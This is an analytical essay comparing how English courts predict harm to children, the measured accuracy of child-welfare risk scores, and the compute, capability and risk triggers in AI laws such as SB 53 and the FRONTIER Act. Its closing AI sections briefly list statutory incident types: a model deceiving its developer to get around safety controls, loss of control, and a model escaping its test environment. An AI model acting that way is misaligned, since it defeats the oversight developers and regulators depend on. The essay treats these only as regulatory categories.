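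People who defend such predictions point out that emotional damage can be as serious as a broken bone. The legal definition of harm includes damage to a child's emotional development, and a girl whose mother keeps telling her that she is ill may suffer for years before anyone notices, and by then it may be too late to help her much. Lord Wilson, who was in the majority, also set limits, saying that a parent's bad character matters only if it affects the care she gives, and that significant harm must be more than the result of "commonplace human failure or inadequacy".

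Critics reply that these limits are hard to apply. An X-ray can show that an arm is broken, but no similar test can show that a mother's lies will damage a child who seems happy now. Harding asks how any expert can analyse future risk accurately enough when so many things might affect it. Judges might also remove children from parents simply because they disapprove of them. In a 2006 case, Mr Justice Hedley wrote that society must tolerate many kinds of parenting, including "the eccentric, the barely adequate and the inconsistent", because the state can't protect children from every consequence of having imperfect parents.

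The prediction in Re B was hard to test because the girl had never lived with her parents. Supporters of the decision could answer that testing it would have exposed her to the predicted harm. That answer is much weaker when a child has already spent years with the parent or relative in question, as the children had in two appeals in 2025.

### Whether the risk justifies the remedy

The Court of Appeal's *N (A Child)* (2025) concerned a two-year-old boy who had lived with his mother almost all his life. She was a 57-year-old Japanese professional who had conceived him with medical help after her husband's death, and she had no family in England. Hospital staff thought she couldn't look after him without prompting. He lived with her in three supervised placements from the age of two weeks, for 21 months in all.

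The people watching her recorded many small failures. The boy twice fell from her lap when she dozed off while feeding him. She gave him a rubber finger toothbrush that could have choked him, and when the foster carer objected, she said the carer was being extreme. She dragged a social worker out of her room by the clothes. In February 2025, after a conversation about the risk of losing him, she shoved him towards the foster carer and he hit his head on the floor. He cried for five minutes, and the hospital found him well.

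No one alleged that the boy had suffered actual harm, and the trial judge described him as "thriving". But in August 2025 she made a care order and a placement order, which lets a council place a child with adopters. The Court of Appeal set both orders aside. Nobody had appealed against the finding that he was likely to suffer significant harm, so the question on appeal was whether that likelihood justified adoption.

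Lord Justice Peter Jackson said that a judge should consider what kind of harm might occur, how likely it is, how serious it would be and what could reduce the risk. The judge should then compare the advantages of each course for the child, and finally ask, "does the risk justify the remedy?"

The trial judge had called the results of accidents at home "potentially catastrophic". But any small child can choke or fall, and she had not worked out how much more likely an accident was with this mother than with other parents. She had also overlooked almost two years without harm, and the help that a nursery or nanny could provide once the mother went back to work.

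The prediction of emotional harm was even weaker. A psychologist thought that the mother usually kept her feelings private and sometimes lost control under the pressure of constant supervision. Lord Justice Peter Jackson observed that many children grow up with difficult parents, and that nobody had shown that her outbursts were likely to harm this boy. On appeal, the council accepted that this risk alone could not justify separating him from his mother.

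The court ordered a new hearing in the High Court and left the boy in temporary care until then, because he had not seen his mother for three months. The judges said they would probably have chosen a supervision order if nothing had changed since the original decision.

In K-H, the danger came from much older events. Three children, aged eight, six and five, had lived with their grandparents for almost three years because their parents had neglected them and abused drugs and alcohol. The children were doing well, but their grandfather had three convictions for sexual offences, committed at 14, 17 and 22, the last in 1984. An uncle who had lived in the house until March 2025 admitted touching a boy inappropriately when he was 11, and having sex with his 15-year-old girlfriend when he was about 20. He denied six other allegations.

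A psychologist rated the risk from each man as very low, and a social worker rated it as low to medium because the men had access to the children. The guardian was not confident that the grandparents could keep the children "100% safe". In June 2025 the trial judge ordered long-term foster care.

The Court of Appeal found two main errors. The trial judge had relied on the uncle's disputed behaviour, and on school reports that the eldest boy had behaved sexually, without deciding whether any of it was true. She had also spoken of a pattern across three generations, but nobody had proved a link between them.

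She had also let one danger outweigh everything else. She accepted that the move would be devastating for the children but thought the abuse they might suffer at home was worse. Lord Justice Peter Jackson wrote that she was weighing "potential risks against certain losses". A court may do that, but it should give a possible harm less weight the less likely it is, and it can't assume that the alternative is safe. Two weeks after the children left their grandparents, the youngest said a foster carer had slapped him, and the council had to move all three again. The Court of Appeal replaced the care orders with 12 months' supervision and said the children should return to their grandparents as soon as possible.

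Judges can also give too little weight to past danger. 1 Crown Office Row's *Darren Howe KC acts for child in appeal over risk assessment* (2025) describes the case of a child under two whose four older siblings already had adoptive families. The trial judge refused a care order and chose 12 months' supervision instead because the mother had recently made progress. The Court of Appeal held that the judge had not properly weighed the family's history against that progress, or given enough reasons for rejecting the experts' advice.

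Proof of actual harm doesn't by itself justify adoption. Solicitors Journal's *Re F (Children)* reports that in July 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned care and placement orders for two young sisters, although the family court had found domestic abuse, an inflicted injury and sustained dishonesty by the parents. The trial judge had not adequately considered whether permanently separating the girls from their family was proportionate.

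## How accurately harm to a child can be predicted

English judges depend on social workers, psychologists and guardians to tell them how much danger a child is in, and these people often disagree, as the psychologist and the social worker did in K-H. A judge can decide who is more persuasive and whether the danger amounts to a "real possibility", but the decision doesn't show how often such forecasts come true.

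### Judgement and scores

One way to predict harm to a child is for a professional to study the family and form an opinion. Another is to put recorded facts about the family into a formula that researchers have worked out from thousands of past cases. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) calls such tools actuarial because, like car insurers, they rely on past associations between an outcome and a set of risk factors. If children whose mothers had been in jail entered foster care more often than others, the formula can give a higher risk score to the next child whose mother has been in jail. Many agencies have used these tools over the past couple of decades, sometimes alongside professional judgement.

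A social worker can notice things that no database contains, such as a father's clothes in the wardrobe of a mother who says he has moved out. But social workers are inconsistent. *Social Worker Decision Making*, which the British government published, found that when caseloads rose, teams in two English authorities took further action on a smaller share of cases, while teams in a third did so on a larger share. Busy periods may bring different kinds of case, but differences in the danger to children probably don't explain why the share fell in two authorities and rose in the other.

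A formula gives identical records the same score, however busy the office is, but it can't account for anything outside the records. Agencies rarely base decisions on a formula alone, so the most useful comparison is usually between professionals' judgments with and without a score.

### Why most warnings are false when harm is rare

Suppose a council receives referrals about 10,000 children, and 1 per cent of them will suffer a serious injury. A tool flags 80 per cent of those children but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

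| | Will suffer a serious injury | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged children, about 7.5 per cent, will suffer a serious injury. The tool finds most of the children in danger, but there are so many other children that a modest error rate among them produces 990 false alarms.

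The share of flags that are correct is *ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*, where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of endangered children the tool flags and *f* is the share of other children it flags. If a tool flags 80 per cent of endangered children and 10 per cent of other children, 47 per cent of its flags are correct when the base rate is 10 per cent. With a base rate of 1 per cent, the tool could flag only 0.8 per cent of other children if half its flags were to be correct.

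The tool is still informative, because a flagged child is about 33 times as likely to suffer a serious injury as an unflagged one. Whether a 7.5 per cent chance of serious injury justifies intervening depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Overall accuracy can be misleading, though. This tool is right about 90 per cent of children, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent while missing every child in danger.

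Hospital screening for child abuse also produces mostly false positives. *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)* describes a set of screening questions that emergency departments used for 24,963 children. The answers raised concern about 868 of them, and a consensus diagnosis confirmed maltreatment in 102, so at most 12 per cent of the positive results were right. The staff saw each child in person and were looking for harm that had already happened, which should be easier than predicting future harm.

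### Two scores in Pittsburgh

The best-known score in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline with a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gives the screener a number from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. The tool uses a county system that links 21 sources of data, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The county wanted the score to help when a call is inconclusive, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The county's guidelines strongly encourage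 screeners to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

Designers of these tools often measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who later enters foster care than to a randomly chosen child who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an internal county report from 2019 put the Allegheny tool's AUC at 0.72, so the tool would rank more than a quarter of such pairs wrongly.

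Critics have worried most about the tool's effect on Black families. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined cases in which screeners had a choice, and compared the county's decisions with a policy of investigating every child the tool classed as high risk.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
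|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Screeners overrode the tool often enough to keep the gap far smaller than it would otherwise have been. The county investigated almost the same share of each group as before, although it may have chosen different families.

One group of children may be in more danger than another, so a gap doesn't by itself show that the tool is wrong. But the records depend partly on whom the county has watched. A parent who gets addiction treatment at public expense appears in the data, while one who pays a private clinic may not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites critics who say the tool therefore increases scrutiny of the poor. It also reports the designers' reply that extra accuracy might justify using the information.

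It is unclear whether the screeners or the tool predicted better. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right about 51.0 per cent of children and the screeners 46.5 per cent. The county then sent them corrected data, partly because some of the children's identification numbers were wrong. With the corrected data, the tool's figure was 48.4 per cent and the screeners' was 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate.

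They also doubt that the comparison was fair, since it scored screeners on predicting foster care, which was not their aim. *AI Mismatches* (2025) explains that child welfare workers focus on whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts two years ahead. Screeners also knew little about how the tool worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which screeners considered it unreliable and made a game of working out how it behaved.

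The county has a much more accurate model, Hello Baby, for deciding which newborns' families to offer the most help. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (2025), its designers, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, report an AUC of 0.93 for predicting whether the county would remove a child before the age of three because of maltreatment. When they tested the model on 13,155 births that they hadn't used to build it, the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores accounted for 54 per cent of all later removals.

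But the county removed only 19.9 per cent of the flagged children, so about four flags in five were false despite the high AUC. The reason is again the low base rate, since the county removed fewer than 2 per cent of all children by that age. (The paper labels the 54 per cent "precision" and the 19.9 per cent "recall", the reverse of normal usage.)

### Disappointing results in England

English researchers got worse results, or at least judged them by a harsher standard. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, reported in September 2020. The researchers worked with four councils and built 24 models to predict eight outcomes. One outcome was whether a child whose case the council had closed would return within a year and then go into care or onto a child protection plan,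 the council's formal plan for keeping a child safe. The base rates ranged from 2 to 17 per cent.

No model reached the pass mark of 0.65 for average precision that the researchers had set before they began. Average precision is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the models on average missed four out of five children at risk, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding the text of social workers' reports didn't reliably help. Ten models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an easy win because it mostly reflected correct answers about children who weren't at risk.

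Hello Baby would almost certainly have failed the same test. When it flagged enough children to find 54 per cent of the removals, only a fifth of its flags were correct, and removals should be even rarer among children with lower scores. Even if every correct flag had been at the top of the list, its average precision could hardly have exceeded 0.63. Its flags were correct half as often as those of the English models, although it found a much larger share of the children it was meant to identify. Much of the contrast between an American success and an English failure therefore comes from the choice of measure.

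Michael Sanders, who led the English centre, told Community Care that anyone who claims such models work should now publish evidence of how well they perform. Hackney council in London had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it didn't bring the expected benefits. Jenny Coles, then president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, pointed out that the study hadn't asked whether machine learning could ever work. More data might have improved just over half of the models.

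But more data may improve predictions only up to a point. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of children and their families to predict six life outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions weren't very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple model. The size of the errors depended heavily on the family, which suggests that the data lacked whatever made some families unusual.

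The challenge shows that a sophisticated method may still produce a poor forecast, even with detailed information about a family. Its six outcomes included school grades and eviction but not maltreatment, so it doesn't show that abuse is equally hard to predict.

### The Colorado experiment

A risk score that is too inaccurate to decide cases alone may still help the people who decide them. The economists Grimon and Mills tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The predicted chance that a child would enter foster care within two years was below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. Even among children with the highest score,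 slightly more than half would probably not enter care in that time.

Grimon and Mills followed the trial's 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. Where teams could see the score, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 each instead of 0.17. An index of six possible signs of maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't.

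The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When they had the tool, the children they did not investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it.

The teams' notes suggest why. With the score available, they wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the formula didn't use. If so, some of the benefit came from summarizing the past rather than predicting the future. The researchers can't rule out that displaying any number at all would have reminded the teams to consider a family's history.

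This is the best evidence that scores can protect children, but it isn't conclusive. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100 for injuries and about 5 times in 100 for the index. Grimon and Mills chose the six signs in advance, but not the way of combining them. They have also corrected errors in earlier drafts, and one error had made the narrowing of health gaps between groups of children look highly significant. The tool's designer is one of the leaders of the research programme that includes the trial, although the hospital records came from outside the child protection agency.

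Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, studied 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Only 3.2 per cent had a code related to maltreatment. Doctors miss some cases, but many of these injuries must have been accidents. In a randomized trial, accidents should be about equally common in both groups, so they make a real effect harder to detect but are unlikely to create a false one.

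Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided which allegations to investigate. They couldn't test this directly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Even on assumptions that favoured it, the score alone would have done no better than the teams that could use it, and it would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

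The teams were also biased. When they didn't have the score, Black children with below-average predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely than similar children to be investigated, and with the score that gap largely disappeared. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But together with the Pittsburgh figures, the trial suggests that people and scores can correct each other's biases.

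### Removal is not the same as injury

The Pittsburgh and Colorado tools all predict whether an agency will remove a child from home, and the English models predicted other official decisions. Researchers use these outcomes as proxies for abuse because no record exists of every child who suffers it. Vaithianathan and colleagues chose removal partly because it involves a court, so it is better evidence of danger than an allegation, which anyone can make.

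A formula trained on removals predicts what officials will do. If officials have been too quick to take children from poor families, the formula will give those families high scores and will look accurate when officials do the same again. The designers of Hello Baby reduced one source of this problem by leaving out health records, which the county had only for people using publicly funded services.

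Researchers can check a proxy against outcomes that depend less on officials. In Colorado, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. In Pittsburgh, children Hello Baby flagged were about 5.5 times as likely as the others to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. The association is strong, but such events were rare, at 1.8 per 1,000 children overall. On those figures, the rate among flagged children was about 8 per 1,000, and more than three-quarters of the deaths and near-deaths happened to children the model hadn't flagged.

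Some tools instead predict another referral to the hotline, which may be a worse proxy for harm. In the Colorado trial, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, but referrals did not clearly fall. New referrals from the police fell by 12.5 per cent and those from schools rose by 7.6 per cent, and either change could easily have been due to chance. Judging the tool by new referrals might therefore have led to the conclusion that it had no effect.

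*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), an audit of a system that scored millions of children, reports that a child was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had passed through the child protection agency. This may reflect real danger, since violence can recur in families, but it also means that one mistaken investigation can raise the scores of several children. Risk scores were also higher for children whose parents had less education or lived in poorer municipalities.

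The system also used only 15 variables about fathers and treated the mother's circumstances as the main source of risk. In the case of the two-week-old girl, it might have given the most weight to the wrong parent. The auditors published these findings six years after their work because nothing required earlier publication.

### What intervention hides

Even with perfect records of injury, an agency couldn't fully check its predictions, because it acts on them. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that a decision to investigate can change the chance of the outcome a tool is meant to predict. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, the outcome that would have followed a different decision.

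Suppose 100 babies each face a 40 per cent chance of injury at home, and a council removes them all. None is injured at home, so a formula trained on injuries may give similar babies a low risk score. A formula trained on removals will give them a high score, but it would do the same if the council had been wrong about the danger to every one of them.

A score can also help cause the outcome it predicts. A high score prompts an investigation, and an investigator who visits the home may find reasons to remove the child that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the child is removed, the prediction counts as correct, whether or not the child would have been harmed.

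Researchers could study only the children whom the agency left at home, but social workers usually leave children there because they seem safe, so the results may not hold for children who were removed. The ideal experiment would leave some apparently endangered children at home at random, but no agency could ethically agree to it. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by randomizing access to the score. Researchers can use that design to tell whether the score improved decisions overall, but not which children the teams were right to investigate.

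Removing children teaches professionals little about how accurately they predict harm, so a social worker who has taken 50 babies from their parents may be too confident in her judgement.

### A better guess and an offer of help

Defenders of these scores say critics should compare them with the decisions staff make without them, not with perfect foresight. Agencies can't investigate every report, and staff often have minutes to choose which ones to pursue. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. A score could be wrong most of the time and still improve on the decisions staff make without it.

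This is a good argument, and the Colorado trial gives it some support. But it only justifies giving social workers a score, not requiring them to follow it. The English pilots don't settle the matter because they compared the models with a fixed pass mark rather than with the accuracy of the social workers who would have used them.

The other defence is that an agency can use a score to decide whom to help. *AI Mismatches* contrasts the two Pittsburgh tools. A false positive from the screening tool can contribute to an unjust separation, while Hello Baby needs only moderate accuracy to be useful because it leads to an offer of support. Hello Baby's designers say that a mistaken offer is unlikely to harm the family and mainly wastes places that others need. They found that the model identified high-risk children far better than simpler rules, such as offering help to poor or teenage mothers.

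Offering help also carries some risk, because the department that offers it can start the process of removing a child, and a frightened mother may avoid services she would otherwise have used. The county scores newborns unless their mothers opt out, and some mothers may not understand what the postcard in their hospital information is for.

Finding the right families also does little good if the help doesn't work. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that home-visiting programmes have had inconsistent results, and that researchers have done almost no rigorous evaluation of help for families with several serious problems at once. Those are largely the families their model is designed to find.

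### From a group to one family

Suppose the two-week-old girl lived in Pittsburgh and Hello Baby put her in the top 5 per cent when it scored her a month later. The county had removed about one in five children with scores in that range from their homes by the age of three. Nobody could tell from her score whether she would be removed, or whether she would be hurt if she stayed. But an official who could visit only one of two babies, and knew nothing else about them, should still choose the one with the higher score.

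A judge would know much more. The father may have finished a course for violent men, and he may have started drinking again last week. He could be grouped with all fathers who have injured a child, with those who have also finished a course, or with those who have finished a course and now drink. As more facts are added, the group contains fewer past cases, until he is the only member. Someone has to judge which facts matter in order to choose the most informative group, even if a formula is used.

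A score also can't prove what happened in the past. If the father denied breaking the older child's arm, a high score wouldn't show that he did it. An English court would have particular difficulty with a tool like Colorado's, which relies mainly on earlier referrals. A referral is an allegation, and English judges aren't allowed to predict harm from unproved allegations. A council that used such a score to obtain a care order would be relying on those allegations, expressed as a number. It could more easily defend using the score to decide which families to visit first, provided it then proved in court whatever its social workers found.

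## What triggers a duty under AI laws and bills

Most laws on frontier models apply to a developer once it uses a great deal of computation to train a model, before anyone has proved that the model can do anything dangerous. An English council, by contrast, must prove something about the particular family to get a care order. But the duties these laws impose are usually much lighter than losing a child, and only a few of the laws and bills would let the state stop a model.

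### From computation to harm

An AI disaster would usually develop in five stages. First, a developer uses computation to train a model. The model turns out to have a capability, such as finding flaws in hospital software. That capability creates a risk if criminals can get hold of the model and hospitals haven't fixed the flaws. Then an incident occurs, such as a thief copying the model's weights. Finally, harm occurs when a hospital's computers fail and patients go without treatment.

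Lawmakers can attach a duty to any stage. A duty that starts early leaves more time to prevent harm, but it also falls on many developers whose models will never hurt anyone. Most statutes use several stages. They may use the amount of computation to decide which companies to cover, risk to decide what those companies must assess, and incidents to decide when they must notify the authorities.

### Computation, capability and risk

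A compute threshold covers every model that took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. American laws and bills mostly use 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A data centre with 25,000 chips, each performing 500 trillion operations a second, would reach the American threshold in about three months and the European one in about nine days.

The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. Officials can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran, which leaves little room for dispute. But computation isn't harmful in itself, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous. Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶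 operations today will be matched in a little over two years by one that takes 10²⁵, which will fall below the threshold. This matters less when the law only requires companies to test and report, because the threshold then only identifies the models most worth checking.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, which tracks the danger more closely than the model's size does. It would cover a small model that can design a virus and exclude a huge one that can only translate novels. But someone has to test for the capability, and the results come after the developer has trained the model, when its weights could already be stolen.

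The wording of a trigger can also be too loose. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", including systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already match or exceed people on some tasks and fall short on others, so what the ban covers would depend on which tasks count.

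A risk threshold depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Unlike the other two, it takes account of safeguards. A model that could help a poisoner poses little risk if only a few researchers in a secure building can use it. The objection is that nobody can measure the risk. Statutes tend to define how big a disaster must be, such as 50 deaths, but require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer who puts the chance at one in 10,000 and an official who puts it at one in 100 could both be applying those words in good faith. In the Benzene case, Stevens at least gave examples of risks that would and would not count as significant.

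### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses training computation as evidence of a model's capability. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

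Using computation as provisional evidence of danger seems better than treating it as the danger itself, because evidence about the particular model can override the computation figure in either direction. However, the definition of capability is odd because it changes as the most advanced models improve. An older model may stop matching them without becoming any safer.

Developers of these models must test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Only the reporting duty depends on harm having occurred, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death or the breakdown of critical infrastructure. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if no one has been harmed.

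The Commission can also demand further safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act scheduled these powers to start in August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Commission can therefore take a model off the market because of predicted harm, but it needs evidence for the prediction.

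### How two states dropped their bans

California's SB 1047 would have done something similar in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

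Earlier versions of the bill let California's attorney general seek penalties for a breach before it had caused any harm. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to limit enforcement before harm occurred, and in August they amended the bill. The amended version let him seek the main civil penalties only if a breach had caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. He could still ask a court for an injunction.

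Under the amendment, a developer that released a reckless model would have broken the law that day but might have paid nothing until someone was hurt. The first penalty also couldn't exceed a tenth of the cost of the computing used for training, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Victims could also have claimed damages, but by Shavell's reasoning, a company that can't pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. This argument was a large part of the case for the bill.

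SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation without showing that anyone has suffered harm.

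Under SB 53, a company could report that its model poses a catastrophic risk and release it anyway, if its framework allowed that. But the law does make a published if-then commitment enforceable as long as it remains in effect. A company can loosen a commitment just before it becomes inconvenient, but if this materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

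SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. But the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The harm requirement is hard to defend in a law meant to produce early evidence, because a developer can't recover stolen weights once someone has used them to hurt people.

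New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban on deployment. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and do not require proof of harm.

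Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the main federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as frontier-safety laws and describes a clause on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting as aimed at all three.

Colorado has also moved from prevention towards disclosure in its law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis replaced the state's 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

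Legislators may have lacked the evidence to justify a ban, as Casper and colleagues' distinction between process and substance would suggest. Developers may also have lobbied harder against bans than against paperwork. Both explanations are probably true, and the outcome alone can't show which mattered more.

### An emergency power for the Commerce Secretary

The leading proposal in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and other co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte wanted Congress to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation".

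The bill starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as a developer grows. A "large" developer is one that over three years has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. An earlier draft relied on annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Spending is a better indicator than revenue of what a developer may build, but because the bill requires both, a developer that spent billions and had no revenue would escape the heavier duties.

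A new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That makes sense if 10²⁶ operations becomes an ordinary amount and most models above it are harmless, but it would be a mistake if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less compute.

The FRONTIER Act copies much of SB 53, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it changes what counts as an incident. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and interprets the bill as covering any model that escapes its developer's closed test environment. Under that interpretation, companies would have to report many events that they don't have to report under SB 53. Fines for failing to report,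 or for breaking the other transparency rules, could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Very large developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a sensible question, but answering it requires the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has.

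The strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one that its developer uses only internally. He would proceed in stages:

1. He makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
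2. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
3. He can then issue a final order if he sets out the facts and his reasons in writing. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington.

Each order would have to describe the circumstances that create the danger and what would end it. Anthropic complained that the June 2026 order gave no such details. That order's restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this bill a provisional order could have covered the whole period without the Secretary making a final finding. He would still have had to tell Congress the basis for the provisional order within three days.

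Whether or not harm had occurred, a developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Trahan's office also says in its summary that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though a future government might still find another ground.

### What "imminent" means

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present chance of a disaster that is still years away, although in ordinary English a risk is imminent when the harm is about to happen. For example, a model that might help someone start a pandemic in three years would pose a present risk.

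That reading would give the Secretary very wide power, since almost any catastrophic risk serious enough to worry about is a present one. A judge might reject it because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. But a terrorist who is using a model to design a weapon won't announce when he intends to release it, so under the narrow reading the Secretary might have to wait until the attack is plainly about to happen, when suspending the model may be useless. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying how soon the harm must be expected, how likely it must be, or both.

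This is less of a problem in English care law. A judge must find that harm is a real possibility, but it needn't be imminent, so a council can act on the danger that a baby will suffer emotional damage years later. In an emergency, a council can get temporary protection on weaker evidence. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders similarly set a low standard for a short restriction and a higher one for a longer restriction, but the definition doesn't clearly confine them to emergencies.

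Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026 that the company had drafted a bill and shown it to people in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable risk of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill represented proposals the company had published in June.

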